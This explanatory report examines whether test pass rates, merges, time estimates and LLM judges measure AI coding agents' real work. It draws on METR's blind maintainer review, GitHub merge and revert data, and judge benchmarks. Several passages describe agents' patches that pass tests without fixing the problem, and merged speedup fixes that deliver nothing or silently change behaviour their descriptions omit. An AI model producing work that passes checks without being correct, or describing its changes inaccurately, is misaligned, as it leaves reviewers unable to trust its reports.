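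METR uploaded each patch to a private GitHub copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed the patches as they would any pull request, but without continuous integration (the builds, tests and style checks that run automatically on every pull request), so METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. It also asked them not to insist on new tests, because nobody had properly prompted the agents to write any. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and rated how far it had got towards being mergeable.

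The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They reviewed several patches for the same issue, each in a separate round, which might have made them stricter or more lenient over time. METR found no sign of this. The chance of acceptance changed by 1.6 percentage points per round, with a standard error of 3.7.

### Why 34% counts as 50%

METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the share of the human patches that the maintainers accepted. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches, which their own projects had once merged, so a model should not need a 100% acceptance rate to count as equally good. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%, meaning they accept its patches half as often as the human ones. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

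In the notation used earlier, where $y$ is the share that a grader accepts and $x$ is the share that is truly good, the adjustment is

$$x = \frac{y}{0.68}$$

This follows from the general formula if the false rejection rate is 32% and the false acceptance rate is zero. So it assumes that maintainers reject mergeable AI patches as often as they reject the human ones, and that they never accept a patch they should have refused. If they sometimes accept such patches, the adjusted scores are too high.

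The 68% baseline comes from finished human patches, which had usually been open to revision after reviewers commented, so it is not the acceptance rate for a person's first draft. It is also based on only 47 patches, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 80%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

### The size of the gap

On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment (standard error 2.2) and 24.2 points below it afterwards (standard error 2.7). These figures imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

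The maintainers accepted about 40% of the patches that passed the tests. After adjustment the figure is 58%, which leaves 42% that they would not merge. METR summarizes this adjusted share as roughly half, which is slightly more pessimistic than these averages.

The gap is too large to be explained by uncertainty in the baseline. It would be about 16 points with a baseline of 54% and about 29 points with a baseline of 80%, and it would disappear only if the baseline were as low as 39%. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as good if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. Without adjustment for the baseline, the result was 23.8 points below the test score.

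The gap varied a lot between projects:

| Project | Maintainers | Adjusted gap, in points (standard error) | Change in gap per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 (4.1) | +21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 (5.2) | +23.7 (10.5) |

Pytest had only one reviewer, so the large gap there could reflect the project's standards or one strict person. The overall standard error of 2.7 assumes that chance variation comes only from the patches. If we treat the three projects as a sample of all projects, the standard error is closer to 8. All three projects show a gap, so its direction is fairly reliable, but other maintainers could easily have produced a figure quite far from 24.

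There is only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance is widening. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the gap seemed to shrink.

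METR also converted the verdicts into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers, and GPT-5's was 39 minutes and 2 minutes. These estimates involve extrapolation because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length. METR's only firm conclusion from them is that the tests greatly overstate the length of task a model can complete to a maintainer's satisfaction.

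### Why maintainers refused passing patches

The maintainers' main reasons for rejecting patches (a fix that did not work, damage to other code, or low quality) varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many fewer patches failed the tests and many more failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's further improvement was mostly in quality, while GPT-5 was substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

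So the maintainers were objecting to more than style. Two re-checks of patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, one by Yu and colleagues and one by Ma and colleagues, found roughly 15% to 30% of them wrong. If that also holds for these patches, then of the 42 in every 100 that are unmergeable after adjustment, 15 to 30 don't work properly and the other 12 to 27 work but fall short of the project's standards. This split is crude because the re-checks covered other agents and a maintainer reading a patch will miss some bugs. But it suggests that better tests could close a good part of the gap.

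Tests can also cover some of the requirements that maintainers raise in review, such as preserving compatibility. *SWE-Gate*, a benchmark from September 2026, turns such requirements into executable tests and runs them alongside the functional tests. *SWE-Gate* reports that many patches that pass the functional tests violate these requirements. Readability and good design are much harder to test this way.

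### Objections to the result

The agents had one attempt and no feedback. In a real project, contributors can often revise a patch after a maintainer requests changes, and an agent could probably make many of those changes if somebody passed the comments on. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems. These are good reasons not to read the result as a limit on what agents can do. The lack of feedback matters less for judging the tests as a grader, because a benchmark also scores the patch as submitted.

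The lack of continuous integration could have affected the results in either direction. Maintainers may have been more cautious without it, or may have missed faults it would have caught. The human patches went through the same review, so the adjustment should remove some of this effect. Some would remain if the agents' patches had more formatting errors, which a style checker would normally have reported to the author before review.

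A more serious objection is that METR counted every patch that failed the tests as unmergeable. It did so partly because people had screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid fixes. Epoch AI had estimated in 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. As a check, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Correcting for this rate narrows the gap by only about 2 points. But the 31 patches were not a random sample, since they came from a pilot and a later check, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. At that rate the gap would be about 12 points, half of what METR reports.

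OpenAI's audit, published two weeks before the study, makes the assumption look doubtful. It examined 138 tasks that a strong model often failed, and failing patches tend to come from tasks like these. More than half had tests that were too strict or checked unstated requirements. If 54% of the failing patches failed only because of such tests, and maintainers would accept those as often as they accept passing patches, the adjusted gap would be about 11 points. But maintainers would then have accepted patches on about six of the 27 issues, when they actually did so on one. The supposition is probably too extreme, since a patch that fails a faulty test can still be wrong.

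Whichever correction is right, the number of passing patches the maintainers refused stays the same, because that count excludes failing patches. The 24-point gap is a net figure, so patches that tests wrongly reject partly offset those they wrongly accept. The 40% acceptance rate among passing patches (58% after adjustment) is therefore a better guide to whether maintainers would merge a passing patch.

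The blinding was also imperfect. METR acknowledges that maintainers might have recognised a human patch that their project had merged, or guessed from a patch's style that an AI had written it. If they were harder on patches they took to be AI work, the gap is exaggerated. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without more explanation, a change that had passed its automatic checks. They were less willing when an AI had written the change, for all eight types of change in the survey, and the drop was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does.

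Maintainers' real decisions show a similar difference. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests that were meant to make programs faster and were reviewed by the same maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. The reviewers could often see who the author was, so the difference may reflect prejudice against agents, worse code from them, or both. METR's comparison is easier to interpret because it was partly blinded.

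### Models released since

The newest model whose code the maintainers reviewed, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a twofold to tenfold shortfall closes quickly.

Some maintainers have seen AI contributions improve. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests the project now receives. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he says that AI fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right within about a year. This is one person's impression of one project, and a maintainer may still request changes to a fix that is roughly right.

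Nobody seems to have repeated the blind review with models from 2026. The nearest evidence comes from benchmarks designed to imitate a maintainer's standards. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard gives each model two scores on Senior SWE-Bench. The basic score counts runs that pass all the tests, and the "tasteful" score counts those that also pass checks on qualities such as avoiding bloat and following the project's usual practices.

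| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Share of basic passes that are also tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.2% | 14.7% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | 35.8% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1% | 6.3% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.5% | 2.1% | 22% |

These shares are close to the 40% of passing patches that METR's maintainers accepted before adjustment. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the tasks are different, automated checks replace the maintainers, and these five models rank only 19th to 23rd on the leaderboard.

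*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 150 tasks for which open-source maintainers wrote the merge criteria. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, scored 51.8% overall and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The tasks are deliberately difficult, so subtracting these figures from a SWE-bench Verified score wouldn't give a new estimate of the gap between passing tests and being merged. The evidence suggests that 2026 models still write a fair amount of working code that a maintainer wouldn't merge, but not how much.

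### How noisy maintainers' verdicts are

The 68% baseline compares today's reviewers with decisions their projects made years ago. It therefore also reflects changes in standards and the artificial conditions of the review, and shouldn't be read as the rate at which maintainers agree with each other. The study also can't show how often two maintainers of one project would agree about the same patch. Scikit-learn had two reviewers, but METR divided the patches between them instead of giving both the same ones.

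Research on related judgements suggests that agreement between raters depends heavily on how precise the question is. In *VeeReview* (2026), people labelled 25 pull requests by how well the checking in each matched the building work. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.154, and one rater's labels for one type of pairing tracked whether the project had merged the pull request, despite instructions to the contrary. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), two raters answered specific questions about each of 150 automated checks to decide whether it correctly captured a project's written rules. They agreed on 94% of the checks, with a kappa of 0.72. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), raters sorted the reasons for rejecting pull requests into broad categories, with a kappa of about 0.90.

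"Would you merge this?" is closer to the open-ended kind of question. It is also the question that matters in practice, and maintainers can answer it using their unwritten knowledge of the project. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier research showing that acceptance also depends on the contributor's reputation, past dealings with the project and responsiveness during review. METR's study design removed most of these influences, but they still affect records of real merges.

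One maintainer's refusal is therefore weak evidence that a particular patch is bad. Averages are more informative but require many reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63 passing patches, so if maintainers accept about 40% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way. Detecting a 5-point difference between two models with reasonable confidence would take roughly 1,500 reviewed patches per model, or somewhat fewer if both attempted the same tasks. Few projects could spare maintainers for that. But a few hundred reviews are enough to estimate how much a test suite's pass rate overstates the share of mergeable work, which is a better use of maintainers' time than ranking models with close scores.

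## Merging without a later revert as a measure of real work

Maintainers have little time for extra reviews, but GitHub already records millions of their decisions about agents' pull requests. Researchers can count the pull requests that a project merged and did not revert soon afterwards. This method needs no tests or rubric, and it covers work that people actually gave to agents. Unlike the reviewers in METR's blind review, though, these maintainers often knew who had written the code, and they had reasons other than its quality for merging or refusing it.

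### How researchers build the measure

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. The procedure has four steps:

1. Attribute each pull request to an agent or a person. Kraishan used labels from AIDev, a public dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan built by searching GitHub for the traces agents leave. It supplied 33,596 pull requests by five agents, all in projects with more than 100 stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark, so stars roughly measure popularity). Another 4,027 came from people.
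2. Record whether the project merged the pull request.
3. Follow each merged pull request for a fixed time, here 90 days. Kraishan downloaded the later commits (saved sets of changes) to one file, the one that the pull request had changed most.
4. Flag a revert if the message on any of those commits reads like one.

Attribution misses a lot of agent work. Codex and Copilot usually work on branches (separate lines of development) whose names start with `codex/` or `copilot/`, Devin has its own account, and Claude Code adds a line to the pull request description. But users can switch that line off, and Codex often records commits under the user's name (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*). The count also depends on how strict the attribution rules are. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*,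 started with 4.6 million candidate agent pull requests and set aside 38% of them, nearly always because a branch name was the only evidence that an agent was involved.

Unmarked agent work can also end up in the human group. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) started with 28,127 pull requests that seemed to come from people and removed 3,447 (12%) because they showed signs of bots or AI help.

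The merge record can also miss work that a project ends up using, because the project can refuse a pull request and still adopt the change. *Merged, Not Measured* describes a pull request in which Devin deleted two lines from crewAI, a framework for building agents. Nobody approved it, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines and merged the change within 14 minutes. A merged pull request may also contain a good deal of human work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite a study of Claude Code in which 45.1% of merged pull requests needed additional changes.

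### Merge and revert rates for five agents

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Share of merged work reverted within 90 days | Merged and not reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% | 78% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% | 68% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% | 58% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% | 53% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% | 46% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% | 38% |

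The last column is Kraishan's merge rate for each agent multiplied by the share of its merged pull requests that were not later reverted. For Codex, that is 0.826 × (1 − 0.061), or about 78%. This assumes that the merged pull requests Kraishan could not follow, including about 16% of Devin's, were reverted at the same rate as the rest.

Counting reverts lowers Codex's merge rate by 5 percentage points, Devin's by 8 and people's by 9, but the ranking stays the same, so "merged and not reverted" mostly measures merging. Codex's merged pull requests were reverted significantly less often than people's, and Devin's significantly more often. Kraishan found no clear difference for the other three agents, but could have missed a fairly large one for Claude Code, which had only 267 merged pull requests.

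Some of the difference in revert rates between Codex and people could come from differences between the projects they worked on. Kraishan calls the human pull requests a matched baseline because they come from 810 projects that also received agents' work. But those projects account for only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests, while the revert rates cover 23,248. At least 58% of the agent pull requests behind the revert rates therefore come from projects with no human pull requests in the sample.

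### Why these rates do not rank skill

People choose which agent to use and what to ask of it, so two equally good agents can have different merge rates. Suppose maintainers merge 90% of each agent's easy fixes and 40% of its hard ones. An agent with four fifths easy tasks would have a merge rate of 80%, while an agent with one fifth easy tasks would have a rate of 50%.

Task type seems to affect whether maintainers merge a pull request. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 agent pull requests in popular Python projects. Maintainers generally merged pull requests for narrow, well-defined tasks more often than those for tasks that required a broad understanding of the project.

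The products also differ in when they open a pull request. Copilot can open a draft by itself, whereas Codex waits for its user's approval, so a Codex user can throw away bad work before GitHub has any record of it. In Popescu and colleagues' sample, the median merged Codex pull request had been open for half a minute. Any real review of pull requests merged that quickly must have happened before they were opened.

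The order of the agents also changes between samples. In Kraishan's data, Devin has a higher merge rate than Copilot, 54% to 43%. Copilot leads 69% to 38% in the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, and 50% to 30% among the fixes for slow code in *Merged, Not Measured*. These last two studies run a few months later and leave out pull requests that are still open, which may explain part of the reversal. A ranking that depends this much on the sample is poor evidence about which agent writes better code.

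### What the revert detector counts

GitHub's revert button writes a standard message, so Kraishan's detector should catch most formal reverts. It may also wrongly flag a pull request that edits a busy file if somebody later reverts an unrelated change to that file, because the message for that revert contains the word "revert". Kraishan does not report checking a sample of the flagged commits by hand.

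If unrelated reverts affected 5% of files in every group, the true rates would be about 1% for Codex, 7% for people and 10% for Devin. The order would be the same, but the rate for people would be about six times Codex's instead of twice. Unrelated reverts probably don't explain Codex's lower rate, because the files it changed received slightly more later commits than the files people changed, which gave them at least as many chances of an unrelated revert.

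The detector misses silent rewrites, in which someone replaces faulty code under an ordinary commit message. One merged fix in *Merged, Not Measured* sped up key lookups in java-util, a Java library, by switching to binary search, but it failed to find a key if the keys had been inserted in descending order. The project corrected this later, and such corrections usually look like normal maintenance. A low revert rate can also reflect a project's habits, since someone working alone may just fix the problem, while a large team may revert first and investigate afterwards.

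Another method is to look for commits that introduced bugs, regardless of what the commit message on the later fix says. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues checked 2,275 merged agent pull requests and as many human ones this way. The agents' work introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This agrees with Kraishan's general finding that merged agent code isn't reverted much more than human code, but both studies leave out the work that maintainers rejected.

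### Conflicting results on churn

Churn is how much code changes after it is added. Two studies measured it differently and reported conflicting results. Kraishan found that none of the five agents had higher churn than people, and that Claude Code's was far lower. In April 2026, Popescu and colleagues reported more churn in agents' code than in people's, with the most in Claude Code's.

Kraishan counted later commits to the most-changed file and divided by the number of lines in the pull request. Popescu and colleagues compared the lines to see how many had changed. If an agent adds 500 lines and somebody rewrites 400 of them the next week in a single commit, Kraishan's measure gives a very low 0.2 commits per 100 lines, while a line comparison shows that 80% of the code was replaced.

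Dividing by size also favours agents that make large changes. Claude Code's median was 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But its median pull request changed 495 lines, while the median human one changed 52. Multiplying these medians gives a crude estimate of about 2.5 later commits per pull request for Claude Code and 2.8 for people, so most of the apparent advantage comes from the size of the pull requests.

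The studies also cover different projects and periods. Kraishan's projects all had more than 100 stars, and the follow-up lasted 90 days. Popescu and colleagues checked after three days, one week and three weeks, and they included many projects with no stars. Those projects accounted for 75% of the Codex pull requests in their data and 40% of the human ones. Code in a new personal project may change quickly no matter who wrote it.

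Popescu and colleagues also start counting churn from the agent's first substantial commit, before review, so changes that a reviewer asked for could count as churn even though the project merged only the corrected version. The differences they found were statistically significant but small. Their line count better indicates whether code lasts, but it can't separate repairs from ordinary development. Neither study establishes that agents' code takes more or less work to maintain.

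### Who merges, and for what reasons

*Merged, Not Measured* examined 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make programs faster, and compared the merged ones with the rejected ones. Including tests made no detectable difference to whether a pull request was merged. The best predictor was the share of earlier agent pull requests the project had merged. Projects that had merged at most 40% of them merged 33% of the pull requests in the study, while projects that had merged over 90% merged 84%.

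A project may have merged few earlier pull requests because they were bad, so this pattern need not reflect prejudice. But it remained after the researchers accounted for the agent, the type of fix and its size. Fixes that mostly replaced existing code also did better than fixes that added new mechanisms.

Merge rates also depended on the author's standing in the project. Projects merged 77% of fixes from accounts that owned the repository and 6% (3 of 48) from accounts with no recorded connection to it. An owner who uses Codex, Cursor or Claude Code typically opens the pull request from a personal account and can merge it without asking anyone. For these three agents, the person who opened the pull request also did the merging in 81% to 95% of cases. Devin and Copilot open pull requests from bot accounts, so someone else has to merge them.

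Developers may check very little before merging their own agent's work. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio, used Codex to write a 19-line fix that was supposed to save frequency data so that zooming would not recalculate it. The owner merged it after four minutes, with no comments. The new code checks a field that it never sets, so it recalculates the data every time.

Self-merging also distorts comparisons between agents and people. In five busy projects during the first half of 2025, *Merged, Not Measured* found that 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's were merged. When only merges by someone other than the author are counted, the figures are 39% and 35%. Much of the human advantage came from developers who merged their own work without anyone's approval. This may also explain part of the gap that Peng and colleagues report for performance pull requests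 up to June 2026, with merge rates of 54.4% for agents and 73.3% for people.

Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Nobody gave a reason for 61% of the rejected performance fixes. Devin closes its own pull requests after seven days without activity, which accounted for 37 of the 480 rejections. Most of those 37 had no comments from a person, so they may have been recorded as failures only because nobody looked at them.

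### Reviews written by AI

Some of the reviewers are now language models. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.8 million agent pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 and found AI reviews on 248,641 of them (8.8%). In 208,145 cases, the same product, most often Copilot, wrote and reviewed the code. There were fewer than 100 such reviews in a quarter in early 2025, but by the third quarter they covered more than 80,000 pull requests.

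The 8.8% applies only to agent work the researchers could identify, and they could not tell whether a person had reviewed the same pull requests. Two products may also run on the same model, so a review by a different product isn't necessarily independent.

A model's review can also look like a person's. At crewAI, a maintainer's account commented on 220 of 283 agent pull requests with reviews labeled as written by a crew of AI agents. On 162 of them, this was the only comment not from the pull request's author. A study that counts comments from human accounts would record all of these reviews as human attention.

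An AI review doesn't decide a merge by itself. Someone other than the author approved only 31 of those 283 pull requests at crewAI, so the AI comments did not amount to automatic approval. But if a maintainer merges because an AI review showed no problems, the merge partly reflects the model's output, including any biases it has as a judge. Using merges to check how accurate LLM judges are is then partly circular. A study can reduce the problem by recording which merged pull requests had an AI review and reporting them separately.

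### Merged fixes that did not work

Performance fixes are a good test of what a merge proves, because researchers can time the old and new versions. *Merged, Not Measured* did this for 30 merged fixes that had also changed a test. It ran each version 12 times at each of three workload sizes and judged the result at the largest. A fix counted as having delivered if it made the code at least 5% faster, by a statistically clear margin, and achieved any speed-up promised in its description.

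Eighteen of the 30 fixes delivered the promised speedup. Three gave a smaller speedup, six showed no clear gain, and three made the program slower. The tests that came with the fixes were little help in telling these outcomes apart. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they passed there too.

The researchers also generated new tests to compare how the two versions behaved. Fourteen of the fixes changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. In ten of these, the new version failed or returned a different result on inputs that the code was supposed to handle. One of these fixes changed a rate limiter, which restricts how often each client can make requests, so that it let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active.

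The researchers chose fixes they could build and time easily, not a random sample. This favours small changes whose gains are easily lost, so the true share of failures may be lower. But all 30 count as successes if the measure is merging, and most would probably also go 90 days without being reverted, because people rarely have a reason to revert a fix that does nothing.

Reviewers seldom had good measurements to judge by. Peng and colleagues found that about 80% of performance pull requests, from agents and people alike, offered some evidence for their claims. In both groups, only about half of those gave a performance number, and the rest relied mostly on argument. In *Merged, Not Measured*, a reviewer had asked for a measurement in 3% of the rejected cases. Merging may be better evidence for other kinds of work, such as a visible bug fix that a reviewer can quickly try.

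### Counting merges without knowing their size

A merge count gives a corrected spelling mistake the same weight as a new database engine. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports on a University of Chicago study in which companies that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39% more pull requests, with revert rates no worse than before. Comparing the same companies with and without the agent avoids many of the problems with ranking agents against each other, but the extra merges could be smaller or less useful than the old ones.

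More code doesn't always lead to more software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied over 100,000 developers and found that the gains from AI tools shrank between writing code and releasing a product. Autocomplete tools alone raised coding activity by 40%, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. In app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. They attribute the smaller gains to the human steps between writing code and releasing it, which AI had not sped up as much.

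The number of lines changed is a poor measure of how much work a code change took. Renaming a function can change thousands of lines in an afternoon, and a two-line fix may take hours to find. Epoch AI and Cognition, the company that makes Devin, instead use language models to estimate how long a person would have needed to do the same work.

### Epoch AI's estimates from merged code

Epoch AI analysed 7,524 pull requests merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. For each pull request, it asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how many hours one experienced engineer who already knew the project would need to produce the same change without AI. The models saw the description, the commit messages, line counts and a sample of the code. Epoch AI told them to judge difficulty from what had changed, so that a long mechanical edit would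 get a low estimate.

Epoch AI took the middle of the three estimates and spread the hours over the days the contributor worked on the pull request. Among 41 core contributors, 8.2% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours unassisted, up from 2.0% a year earlier. The 2.0% represents only two days out of 101, but the share was about 1% in each of the next two quarters, so the rise in 2026 looks real.

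The checks on these estimates mostly test consistency. The three models ranked the pull requests in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. They agreed much less on the number of hours. On the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, for example 30 hours compared with 12. When Epoch AI repeated 20 estimates with more reasoning, the median estimate changed by about 10%. Giving the models the full code and tools for reading files made almost no further difference.

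Epoch AI had no human estimates for these pull requests, so its results don't show that the estimated hours are right. METR had earlier found that model estimates based on full transcripts of agents' work were within a factor of two or three of people's, but Epoch AI warns that this doesn't carry over directly to estimates based on finished code. The trend is more trustworthy than the 24-hour threshold, as long as the models' errors stayed about the same over the period, which they may not have. If agents add more tests and the models' estimates include them, the estimated hours go up even if the useful work doesn't.

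### Cognition's estimates from whole sessions

Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes a system that reviews complete Devin sessions, including the user's messages. A session that produced pull requests counts as productive if somebody merged at least one of them. For other sessions, such as bug investigations, a model decides whether the work was productive. An agent then estimates how long the work would have taken an engineer with the right expertise. The estimate excludes Devin's detours and anything the user had already worked out, so if the user supplied a detailed plan, it covers only the time needed to carry out that plan.

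Cognition validated the system by asking 126 users how long 258 of their sessions would have taken without Devin. It used 25 of the sessions to develop the prompts and tested on the other 233. The system's estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with the users' on a logarithmic scale, and about half were within a factor of two of the user's. On the sessions with line counts, the number of changed lines explained only 27% of the variation in the users' answers. An estimator given only Devin's edits did better than line counts but worse than one given the whole session. This is a reason to doubt estimates based on merged code alone, like Epoch AI's.

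The uncorrected estimates were about half of what users reported, so Cognition roughly doubles them. It describes the corrected estimates as approximately unbiased but does not say which sessions it used to fit the correction. If they were the same 233, the average error on the logarithmic scale would be zero by construction. Even after the correction, the users' total was 1.4 times the system's. Errors that cancel out on a logarithmic scale still leave an underestimate in hours. For example, if the true time behind a two-hour estimate is equally likely to be one hour or four, the average is 2.5 hours. Cognition leaves this gap uncorrected so that its totals err on the low side.

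The estimates are low only compared with what users said. The users were guessing about work they had not done, and in the interviews they knew they were talking to the company that sells Devin. If they overestimated, the correction inflates every later estimate. Adding up many sessions reduces random errors but doesn't remove a bias that most users share.

Time estimates are also a poor measure of how much time AI saved. Epoch AI calls its figures an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. But they are an upper bound only if the models don't underestimate the hours, as Cognition's did before the correction. The estimates don't measure quality either. Epoch AI instructs the models to treat every merged change as successful, and Cognition acknowledges that its filter misses defects found after merging. Under either method, a fix like the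 one in wavesurfer.js would be counted as the time it takes to write 19 lines, even though it doesn't work.

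## How accurately a model judges correctness without running the check

A language model can grade work that has no tests and that no maintainer has reviewed. Researchers measure how often its verdicts are right by giving it work whose correctness they have already established, usually by running code. On short programs, current models miss few bugs, and most of their mistakes are rejecting correct code. When models grade an agent's actions from a transcript, they tend instead to pass incorrect work, especially the weaker models.

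### What goes into a judge call and what comes out

A judge's prompt combines a task, a response to grade and an instruction. The response can be bare code, code with its author's remarks, or, for an agent, a transcript of messages and tool calls. Jiang and colleagues tested 12 judges and found that accuracy was slightly higher when they saw a model's whole reply (71.4%) than when they saw only the code (70.3%) or the code without comments (69.3%). The prompt can also include a reference solution or the text of the tests. *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes* (2025) reports that judges given the tests did significantly better than judges given no reference, although neither group ran anything.

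A judge can be instructed to give a verdict, give a score, or pick the better of two responses. Scores work badly for correctness, mainly because they often tie. Jiang and colleagues had judges score each program from 1 to 5 in pairs where one was right and the other wrong, and about half the pairs tied. Qwen3-32B, an open model, gave the right program the higher score in 39% of pairs and the wrong one in 11%, so when the scores differed, the right program had the higher one 78% of the time. When the model had to choose between the two programs directly, it was right about 75% of the time.

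Researchers then have to extract the verdict from the judge's reply. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had judges fill in a fixed form with a verdict (correct, buggy or abstain), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason. The confidence can be nearly useless. Gemma 4 31B reported full confidence on 224 of 228 items and was wrong on about a fifth of them. Other researchers let the judge write freely and search the text for a YES or NO, which sometimes fails. In *ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark for work on websites, 45 of 600 replies from a judge contained no readable verdict. The study left these replies out, but counting them as rejections can give a different error rate.

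One can also use the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) where the verdict belongs, instead of reading the written verdict. Adding up the probabilities for YES and for NO gives a graded answer, but requires a rule for which tokens count. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) found that a simple rule for NO matched 765 tokens in one model's vocabulary, including " not" and " November". Switching to exact matches barely changed the results, presumably because the model gives "November" almost no probability at that point.

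### Choosing the correct program from a pair

CodeJudgeBench, the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, contains 5,352 pairs based on 1,055 programming-contest problems. In each code generation pair, one program passes all the unit tests and the other fails at least one. Each repair pair contains two attempts to fix a faulty program, and each test generation pair contains two test cases, one with the wrong expected output. Each judge sees every pair twice, in opposite orders, and has to pick a winner, so guessing scores 50%.

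| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.9% | 75.1% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Self-Taught 70B | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |

The first four are reasoning models, which write out a long analysis before they answer. Reasoning mattered more than size or special training. Qwen3-8B did better than Self-Taught, a model about nine times as large that Meta trained specifically to judge.

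Reversing the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of them, did better when the correct program came second. Averaging over both orders keeps this from distorting a benchmark score, but someone who asks only once doesn't get that correction. In the July 2026 version of the study, Jiang and colleagues also found that variable names and misleading comments affect verdicts.

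Accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. In one test, each problem came with five solutions by the same model, and a judge succeeded only if it preferred a correct solution to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 82% of problems when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the solutions, but on only 42% when it had written them itself. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate fell almost as much, from 73% to 44%. Wrong solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger programmer, were apparently harder for any judge to spot, not just for Gemini itself. If this holds generally, a judge will overrate strong coding agents relative to weak ones, because it misses more of their errors.

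On the code generation pairs labelled hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62% and most other judges scored below 50%. These scores understate the judges' general accuracy, because Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many of the top judges got a pair wrong.

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better. The pairs also can't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, because the judge is told that exactly one program in each pair is correct. In practice, a judge usually has to decide whether a single program is correct.

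### Rejecting correct programs

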